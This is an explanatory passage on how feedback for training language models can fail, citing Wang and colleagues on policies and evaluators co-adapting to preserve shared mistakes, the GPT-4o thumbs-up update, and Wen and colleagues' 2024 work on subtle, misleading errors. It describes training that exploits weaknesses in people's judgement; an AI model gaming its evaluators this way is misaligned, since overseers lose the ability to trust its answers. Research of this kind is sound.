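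Each round of feedback takes more of people's time. Language models can judge answers more cheaply, but they also miss some mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can also adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared mistakes. The thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update came from people using the product, so the update shows that fresh feedback does not fix the problem if the signal is flawed.

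When training exploits weaknesses in people's judgement, that judgement has to improve. Evaluators can take more time, or they can use language models to break a task into parts, write tests or criticise an answer. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. The correct answers in their question-answering task came from three to five people per question, working without a time limit, so they considered such judgements too costly for large-scale training.
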